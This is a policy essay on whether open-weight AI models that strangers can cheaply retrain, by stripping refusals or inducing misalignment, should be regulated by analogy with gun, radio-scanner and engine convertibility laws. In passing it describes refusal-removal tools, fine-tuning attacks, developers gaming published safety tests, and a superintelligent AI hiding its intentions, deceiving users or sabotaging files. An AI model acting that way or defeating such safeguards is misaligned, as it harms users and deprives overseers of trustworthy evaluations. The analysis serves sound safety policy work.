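One objection to the third premise is that the person who retrains the model is the wrongdoer. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, told Michigan Public that AI models are simply tools, much like search engines, and that criminals use them for that reason. On this view, the law should punish the scammer or the bomber, not the developer, just as opponents of the pistol laws would punish whoever fits the switch.

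Developers can still have duties even if the converter is to blame, just as federal law punishes people who convert guns and also puts duties on manufacturers. Punishment after the fact may not deter anyone, because an altered model can run on a private computer without an internet connection, and the police may learn of it only after a crime, if then. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models signed by Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, among others, concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

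*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that downloaded weights also cannot be recalled. ATF could write to the buyers of York's Sten copies and ask for the guns back. A developer that publishes weights has no list of everyone who holds a copy, and anyone who does can make more. This is a good argument for acting before release.

A rule restricting the public release of AI models may achieve little, because once one capable model is public, blocking the next adds protection only if the next is more dangerous. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, by itself, moves the problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. An American ban would not bind developers in China, and Amodei notes that the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses.

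MacCarthy thinks enforcement would work better than this suggests, because most people get models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach the companies that operate those sites and servers. Ordinary businesses would then find a banned model about as attractive as stolen credit cards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

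This is probably right for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, and wrong for small ones, which fit on a laptop and which people can share directly. Weidmann is already preparing to keep his program available if hosting sites remove altered models. MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and servers are the real gap, and hopes for cooperation with China.

Astral Codex Ten gives a different reason to doubt the third premise. The post predicts that open models will eventually become a problem, but argues for waiting. Criminals would carry out some expensive hacks, the public would panic, and the government would ban open models long before the internet collapsed. Campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and still fail. The post acknowledges that this reasoning may not hold if AI advances so fast that the first attack with a biological weapon is a very large one.

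Waiting is a reasonable policy for harms that arrive gradually, even though a late ban would not recall models already released. It suits misalignment less well. The same post says that waiting would be folly with a superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. But the post also argues that open models add only a limited amount to this danger, since closed models would reach superintelligence first and, if their developers had aligned them, could help people prepare. The third premise therefore depends on the harm in question, and it is weakest for ordinary crime that leaves time to respond.

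### Regulating the conversion part instead

Federal law classifies a switch that makes a pistol fire automatically as a machine gun, but not the unmodified pistol. An equivalent rule for AI would restrict harmful datasets, add-on weights and programs that remove a model's refusals. This approach is attractive because developers could still publish models and companies could still fine-tune them.

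Metal gun parts are easier to control than the datasets used to retrain a model, because somebody has to make each part and customs officers can find it in a parcel. A dataset can be copied for free and has no serial number. *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable objects, and that copying weakens any strategy based only on limiting distribution. Many datasets also have legitimate uses. Even if someone can't download a set of bad medical advice, they can easily have a model write one.

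A program whose only function is to remove refusals is a better target for regulation because it is fairly close to a part made "solely and exclusively" for conversion. But some of its users have legitimate purposes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, told Michigan Public that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and Hunter said the police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. A law could license such users, as federal law licenses gun makers, but the program would eventually leak.

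Gun law has run into the same difficulty now that people print switches at home. New Jersey and at least three other states have responded by restricting the files, according to Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026). Because of New Jersey's law, Defense Distributed screens its visitors and turns away state residents who lack a federal firearms licence, though it still publishes its files. So a rule on files can influence an identifiable company, but it does much less about an anonymous person who already has the files.

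These weaknesses explain why some states went on to regulate the pistol itself. They are worse for AI, which gives some support to regulating the model, but they don't justify leaving the parts unregulated. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness is not all or nothing, and that the law can treat the components of an AI system separately. For example, a legislature could restrict a dataset built to implant deception without deciding whether to restrict model weights in general.

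### Open research and closed developers

A convertibility test would most burden developers that publish their weights. The signatories of the open letter argue that open models let startups, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without depending on a few suppliers, and that outside researchers find flaws a closed company might miss. Weidmann fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* similarly warned in 2023 about centralising power in the name of safety.

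Commercial interests make the dispute more bitter. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the full headline of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Amodei denies wanting a ban or protection from competitors. He proposes mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and several others rent out servers.

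Any accurate test of how easily strangers can retrain a model will favour companies that keep their weights private, even if the same test applies to every developer. Customers can sometimes retrain a closed model through its developer's service, as MacCarthy points out, but that developer can tighten its checks or shut the service down, and an open developer can do neither.

A broad rule would also hinder research. Domingues and colleagues, Schreiber and Goldstein, and most of the others who measured how models become misaligned needed open weights for their experiments, so such a rule could make it harder to learn which models are convertible. Restricting the test to very capable models would spare much of this work, but it would still hinder research on those models, which matter most.

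The supposed safety benefits of openness are harder to assess. Wroe accepts that millions of users may well fix bugs, as they do in open-source software, but replies that security experts mainly fear deliberate misuse. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and wants tests to settle the matter. *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), whose author favours open weights, fairly says that both sides accept that open models can create risks. They disagree about when those risks justify restricting a release, and the gun precedent cannot settle that question.

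### The Second Amendment and the First

A state that restricts guns has to satisfy the Second Amendment's historical test, set out in *Bruen*, and the history is disputed. Everytown Law says that personal gunmaking was rare at the founding, while the Texas judge in the ATF case found that it was common.

Open Source Defense would like the Second Amendment to protect AI as it protects guns. A court would first have to accept that a language model is one of the "arms" people have a right to keep, which seems hard to argue for a program that mostly writes text and code. The Third Circuit's ruling in the New Jersey case offers little support. The court dismissed the Second Amendment claim because the challengers had not alleged that the law had stopped any of them from printing a gun, and it remarked that a right to make guns free of any major regulation would be novel.

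For AI, the more serious claims come from the First Amendment, which protects speech. Around 2000, three federal appeals courts considered whether computer code is speech. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit held that a mathematician's encryption program was expressive because cryptographers use such code to explain their ideas, though the court later withdrew the opinion. The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code in general (the version of a program that people can read). In *Corley*, the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to a program for unlocking DVDs but still upheld the restriction because it targeted what the code made a computer do.

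Krause and her colleagues took a narrower view in 2026. They held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever claims its protection must show that the use in question expresses something. A court should look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what it conveys. Code that only performs a function gets no protection. The judges dismissed the case because Defense Distributed had not explained what its files were or what they communicated, and they did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. Everytown Law read a little too much into the ruling when it welcomed it as a finding that the Constitution does not stop states from restricting such files.

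Model weights would probably do badly under these criteria. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) points out that even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers and understand them. People distribute weights so that machines can run them. He allows exceptions, such as when a person publishes weights to protest regulation or when a restriction stops people from using models at all. Even in the protest case, the government could win if the restriction served an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and limited no more speech than necessary.

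Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against free-speech protection for model weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict weights for what they do, since weights generally express nothing. Others are more cautious. Another Lawfare article warns that laws may fail on free-speech grounds if lawmakers are careless about what exactly they regulate. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

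Some of the materials used to convert a model have a stronger claim to protection as speech than its weights do. People can read a dataset of medical advice or a short program, and a paper that explains a training method is ordinary speech. Regulating the conversion parts, which is the easier course for guns, may therefore be the harder one for AI.

A test of misalignment could also raise a free-speech problem that a test of dangerous abilities largely avoids. Researchers often measure misalignment by scoring what a model says, including its opinions about whether AI should rule over people. A law that penalised a developer because its model could come to express such opinions would look uncomfortably like regulation of ideas. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's output is generally not protected human expression. Even so, a legislature would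 be safer defining misalignment by conduct, such as sabotaging a user's files.

The Supreme Court may clarify some of this. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more", or only code with further signs of expression. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) listed New Jersey's opposition, filed on November 25, but no decision on whether to take the case.

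### Present character or hazard of release

The conclusion that ease of conversion should "count against the model" is ambiguous. It could mean that if a model can easily be retrained to behave badly, its good behaviour was always superficial. Or it could mean that publishing such a model is dangerous, regardless of how it behaves now.

Some evidence supports the first reading. Nadaf found that a model contained a pattern linked to reckless speakers before anyone retrained it, which suggests that something in the model was already ready to produce misbehavior.

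But the same reasoning works in reverse. Wang and colleagues needed very little retraining to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again on their main test. If ease of change revealed a model's true character, the misaligned version would have been good underneath. A model can contain the ingredients of both kinds of behaviour, and how quickly someone can switch between them is weak evidence of which one it will show without further retraining. Many people would behave terribly after a brain injury, but nobody treats that as evidence of their character today. Testers would do better to judge a model's present character by examining it as it is, including under pressure and when it could gain from deceit.

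Whether easy retraining is treated as evidence of bad character or as a hazard affects which models it counts against. A model's character is the same whether its weights are stored on a company's server or on a million laptops, so evidence of bad character would count against closed models too. The hazard depends on who has access to the weights. A model that strangers could retrain into misalignment in ten minutes may be quite safe while its developer controls every copy.

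Gun law's convertibility rules deal almost entirely with the danger that a gun could be altered. Congress covered starter guns because they can be converted to fire live ammunition, and California's legislators restricted sales of easily converted pistols but let police officers keep buying them. ATF's rulings on guns "designed to shoot" automatically come closer to judging what a gun already is, because ATF treated the ease of altering the KG-9 as evidence that it was already a machine gun. But ATF was describing the pistol's parts, which an examiner can remove and inspect, and the unaltered pistol still fired one shot at a time. The gun precedent can therefore support an argument for conditions on publishing a model's weights, but showing that the model is already misaligned would take other evidence.

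## How could an ease-of-conversion test for models be written?

A legislature that wanted to put conditions on publishing easily converted models would have to define how easy conversion must be for the conditions to apply. Executive Order 14110 never did, and the Texas judge thought ATF's eight factors left people unsure how the rule applied. Some laws on other products are more exact about skill, tools, time or money.

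### Imitation guns, radio scanners and engines

Britain's *Firearms Act 1982* treats an imitation gun as a real one if it looks like a firearm and someone can readily convert it into one. "Readily" means the work takes no special skill in making or adapting guns, and no tools beyond those people commonly use for building and maintenance at home. The accused has a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the imitation was convertible.

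A court applying this test doesn't have to estimate hours or weigh factors. The test can be narrower than the US standard, whose statute gives a starter gun as its example of a convertible weapon. According to *R v William Bewley* (2012), published by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, the Court of Appeal found in 2012 that a starting pistol fell outside the British test. The test also has no time limit, so a conversion that took a month of simple work with household tools would count. A five-minute conversion that needed a specialist tool would not, even if anyone could order the tool online.

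US law on radio scanners leaves more to the regulator. In 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to refuse authorisation to any scanner that could pick up mobile phone frequencies or was capable of "readily being altered by the user" to do so. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, leaves the FCC to define that phrase. The FCC's rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Scanning receivers and frequency converters used with scanning receivers*, gives an explicitly incomplete list of alterations that count. A manufacturer therefore knows that certain designs fail, but can't be sure that any other design passes.

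The words "by the user" also seem to exclude radios that only a repair shop could alter. A bill before the U.S. Congress in the late 1990s would have removed those words and required the FCC to keep revising its rules as technology and behaviour changed, but neither change is in the current statute. The same words would leave a serious gap in a law on AI models, because many people who use a converted model never convert one themselves.

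The most exact of these laws concerns engines. Manufacturers must show that an engine meets emission standards at every setting that someone could practically reach after sale. An older rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustable parameters, requirements* (2011), asked only whether a person could normally reach the setting with "ordinary tools". Section 1068.50, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, applies from model year 2027 and sets numbers for physical adjustments:

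| Engine power | Person | Tools | Time | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW | Typical user | Ordinary tools such as screwdrivers and wrenches | 15 minutes | $30 |
| 30 to 560 kW | Qualified mechanic | Also other hand tools and supplies sold in shops or online | 60 minutes | $60 |
| Above 560 kW | Qualified mechanic | Anything available | 60 minutes | No limit |

EPA's dollar limits rise with inflation and exclude labour and tools, and its time limits exclude time spent shopping for parts. The agency also disregards some "extraordinary measures", such as removing the cylinder heads or making a special tool to defeat the design, but it does count buying such a tool once it is on sale.

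A manufacturer can check most of this by timing a mechanic who attempts the adjustment. The time limit is arbitrary, since an adjustment that takes 61 minutes is hardly safer than one that takes 59. EPA can accept this partly because the consequence is mild. An adjustable engine is still legal if it meets the emission standards across its whole range of adjustment. A numerical limit that decided whether someone went to prison, or whether a company could publish a model, would need a much better justification.

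### The reference converter

People broadly agree on what a qualified mechanic can do, but not on who might retrain a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. One company, Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars of computing on an attack. Others refer to "well-resourced" attackers without specifying the resources, and some describe no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no description.

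Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The lowest tier for money ends at $1,000 and the next at $50,000. The tiers for time run from less than a day to more than six months. Real cases can help a legislature choose among these tiers. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Converting a model would be only part of such a plot, so a law aimed at small terrorist cells might set its spending limit in the low thousands of dollars.

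Skill is harder to specify. Zhang puts anyone who alters a model's weights in the "expert" tier, the second-highest of five, yet journalists have removed a model's refusals in minutes with a free program. It would be safer for a law to describe the person attempting the conversion, such as someone who can program but has never trained a model, and let the tester find out what that person can do with the available tools.

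But a typical user's skill may be the wrong standard for the test. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. One conversion can supply every user, which is not true of a pistol. The test should therefore assume the skill of the least capable person likely to publish a converted copy, who may be much more skilled than the people who use it.

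The law must also say whether the test assumes that the converter already has suitable data. It could sensibly follow the engine rule's treatment of special tools, counting the cost of making a dataset if no suitable one exists, but only the cost of downloading one once somebody has published it. A model that passed the test could then fail it later because someone else published a suitable dataset, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

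### What to count as cost

Training steps are a poor unit for a statute. O'Brien and colleagues had difficulty comparing their attacks with earlier ones because the studies used different models, data, batch sizes and settings. A step on a large model with a large batch can take thousands of times as much computing as a step on a small one. Dollar costs are easier to compare and better indicate who can afford the work.

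Even a dollar limit is ambiguous, because it could cover every trial or only the successful one. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and attack, and reported the most harmful result that kept the model useful. The first person to convert a model may have to pay for all the failed trials, but if they publish the settings, everyone else pays for one run. A law aimed at the spread of converted models should probably count only the successful run, though this makes every model look easier to convert than it was for the first person.

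A pass or fail at one compute budget also doesn't show how close the result was. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes this point about prompt-based attacks, and found that the compute needed varied by up to about five times between kinds of harm within the same model. The compute needed for retraining could vary in the same way. If a model resists conversion on average but takes little compute to convert for one very serious kind of harm, the average is misleading, so the test should use the serious harm that requires the least compute.

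### The end state and the ability that remains

For lost refusals, the end state could be a minimum rate of useful answers to a set of dangerous requests. For misalignment, it could be a minimum rate of misconduct, such as deceiving the user during tasks that don't call for it. The minimum rate chosen also determines how much testing is needed. A tester who sees no misconduct in 300 independent trials can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the tester ran only 30 trials and saw none, they could rule out only rates above about 10% with the same confidence.

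The result of a misalignment test would also depend on what training data the converter may use. If the converter may train a model directly on examples of deception, probably every open-weight model would become misaligned easily, and the test would not help regulators identify safer models. Models do differ in how easily they become misaligned when the converter may use only data with an honest purpose, or narrow data such as flawed code. But that version measures the risk of accidental misalignment, as when an ordinary company adapts a model for its customers. A law could reasonably include both versions, as long as it did not treat passing the accident version as evidence that a model resists sabotage.

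Current practice offers little help in writing such a test. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. Thinking Machines, the AI company that published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, had outside testers look for scheming and sabotage in its Inkling models before releasing them in 2026. It also retrained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, but it reports testing those versions only on dangerous knowledge and hacking.

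The altered model must also remain useful. The engine rule similarly excludes an adjustment that raises emissions only by making the engine run so badly that the operator would notice. The choice of limit on lost ability matters, because some models became markedly more harmful when Hossain and colleagues relaxed theirs from 10% to 20%.

Hossain and colleagues measured the loss with 560 questions. On a test of that size, chance alone would typically move the score of a model that gets about 50% by about two percentage points, while a 10% loss would lower it by only five. A single test can also miss damage to other abilities, though in their experiments a loss of at least 10% on this one usually came with a similar loss in mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions. A regulator would want more questions, and questions about the abilities that make the particular end state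 dangerous.

### Comparison with models already available

Thinking Machines knew that anyone could remove Inkling's refusals. It still published the weights because the retrained versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and were comparable to existing open models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern that OpenAI's researchers had about gpt-oss, that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. A law could prevent this by comparing every new model with those available on one fixed date, but after a few years it would block models no more dangerous than ones already widely available. A better compromise might be to let developers compare their models with current ones, while the regulator reviews the total increase in risk each year and can stop accepting such comparisons. Under either rule, the tester has to retrain the models used for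 comparison as well, because otherwise the test would compare a converted model with unconverted ones.

### Who tests, and how often?

Developers know their models best and can test before release, but they have an interest in a good result. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. Some of that gap may come from honest failure to think of a stronger attack.

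The scanner and engine laws let regulators share the work of testing. The FCC may authorise private laboratories to test devices and may accept their certificates as initial evidence that a device complies. The EPA lets the manufacturer declare how far an engine setting can move, but it can inspect engines at any time and buy them for testing. An AI regulator could similarly let accredited laboratories run most tests and repeat a few itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that retraining attacks are expensive to run across the thousands of models that people share. The regulator could not test them all, so the testing duty would have to apply only to models above some level of ability.

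Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change in a model's training data, later training, design, use of tools or form of release. Those are all changes the developer makes, but a model can also become easier to convert without being changed, so the test also needs to be repeated on a schedule or whenever a new attack is published. Similarly, if EPA learns from engines in use that a supposedly fixed setting was adjustable, it may reconsider the manufacturer's claims for a later model year.

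### What follows from failing

The lightest consequence is disclosure. A developer would publish how easily its model could be converted in testing, and hospitals or banks could consider the results before adapting the model. Disclosure doesn't require an arbitrary cut-off. Criminals could also use the results to choose a model, although they could probably get this information without disclosure.

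A law could instead require the developer to strengthen the model. That makes sense for accidental misalignment, where models already differ in how well they resist it. For refusals, the requirement would currently amount to a ban, because the known defences have failed.

Developers can limit a model's release to different degrees. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort models into three zones. A green model's risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has altered it, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, for example to approved researchers or through a service that the developer controls. For a red model, the developer suspends release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, starting with selected security partners and publishing the full weights only after safety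 evaluations. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* likewise suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

The green zone works much like the engine rule. A developer passes if the model is acceptable both as released and after any change others can easily make, so a weak model could qualify even if its refusals can be removed.

A model that fails the test after release is much harder to deal with, because its weights are already public. The regulator could ask hosting sites to stop offering the model and warn the people who defend likely targets, but the failure would mostly affect what the developer may publish next.

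### An invented example

Suppose that, under a law, a model fails if a competent programmer can bring it to a defined harmful end state for less than $1,000 while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. In this invented example, testers examine three models. Reaching the end state costs $50 for model A and $5,000 for model B. For model C, the testers spend $100,000 and don't get there. Suppose also that the cost of conversion halves every year.

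| Model | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $25 | $12.50 | $6.25 |
| B | $5,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $625 |
| C | Over $100,000 | Over $50,000 | Over $25,000 | Over $12,500 |

Only A fails on the day of release. B still passes after two years but fails during the third. In general, a model that costs c to convert today will fall below a limit L after

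t = log₂(c / L)

years, which is about 2.3 years for B. C should last at least 6.6 years, but the testers know only that it costs more than they spent, so they cannot say when it will fail.

A legislature that wanted a model's conversion cost to stay above the limit for T years could require it to be at least L × 2ᵀ today. For five years, that is $32,000. B would then fail immediately and C would pass.

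The result also depends on seemingly minor choices. If the limit were $10,000, B would fail today. If A's $50 covered only one run and the law counted 40 trials, A's cost would be $2,000 and it would pass.

The steady halving is the least realistic part of the example, because conversion costs can fall suddenly when someone releases a free program or dataset. B might then drop from $5,000 to almost nothing in a week. A safety margin gives some protection against gradual progress but very little against a sudden drop like this.

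### Cut-off dates and safe harbours

New tests usually come with a starting date. ATF exempted guns made before certain of its rulings, and Congress gave scanner makers a year after the FCC's regulations took effect before the ban on manufacture and import began. A starting date lets companies plan, but it carries a special risk for AI, because a developer that expects its model to fail has a reason to publish the weights before the deadline, and they will then be available permanently. A short notice period would reduce the rush but would be somewhat less fair to developers whose models are nearly finished.

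The law would also need to define when a changed model counts as a new one. Otherwise, a developer could keep improving an exempt model under the same name. The definition could reasonably use the changes that Tse and colleagues treat as reasons for a new test.

Under a safe harbour, a company that takes a specified precaution is not in breach. In the engine rule's safe harbour for software, a programmable setting does not count as adjustable if the manufacturer protects access with a password or encryption and takes adequate steps to keep the passwords and keys from spreading. The nearest equivalent for AI would protect a developer that keeps its weights secure and screens what customers do with its fine-tuning service. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypting published weights so that people can run or modify them only with authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated it on a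 leading model.

Basing a safe harbour on a particular training method would be risky, since researchers needed little more than a year to find a cheap way around much of the protection that data filtering provides. A company that filtered its data in good faith shouldn't face a penalty for that discovery, but its next model shouldn't pass automatically.

The engine rule usefully separates oversight from bad faith. If EPA finds that a manufacturer overlooked an adjustable setting, it can require the company to treat the setting as a defect. If the company deliberately misrepresented the setting or otherwise acted in bad faith, EPA can also act against its certificate. People who merely download a model would need protection too, and the British defence for someone who had no reason to suspect an imitation gun was convertible would suit them well.

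### Designing for the published test

Once a law describes its test, developers have a reason to protect models against only that test. Hossain and colleagues found, for example, that defences that held up against a weak attack collapsed under a strong one. Tse and colleagues also warn that evaluation methods can make safeguards seem more durable than they are.

Developers can design around every exact term in the test. If the law lists three training methods, a developer can make a model that resists those three. If it uses one public exam to check for lost ability, a developer could make the model's score on that exam drop sharply after any retraining. The converted model would then seem too damaged to count, even if it could still help a criminal. Manufacturers can get around the engine rule in a similar way, by designing a part so that reaching it takes one of the excluded "extraordinary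 measures".

Keeping the whole test secret would prevent much of this, but developers would have no fair warning. It would be better to publish the end state, the budget and the scoring, and keep the datasets and training settings private. Developers would then know what the law requires without knowing exactly how an inspector will check. The legal standard should also cover any method within the budget, so that passing the official test is good evidence of compliance but not a guarantee.

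That standard burdens honest developers, who can't try every method. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but can't show it to be safe. Testers can likewise prove that a model is convertible by converting it cheaply once, but a hundred failed attempts may only mean that they missed something.

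A regulator could look for conversion methods that the original test missed by offering a reward to anyone who converts an approved model within the legal budget. Some AI companies already pay people who report flaws in their systems. The reward would attract people with no stake in the original result. To receive it, they would have to report the method privately and destroy the converted copy, though the regulator would have trouble enforcing the destruction.
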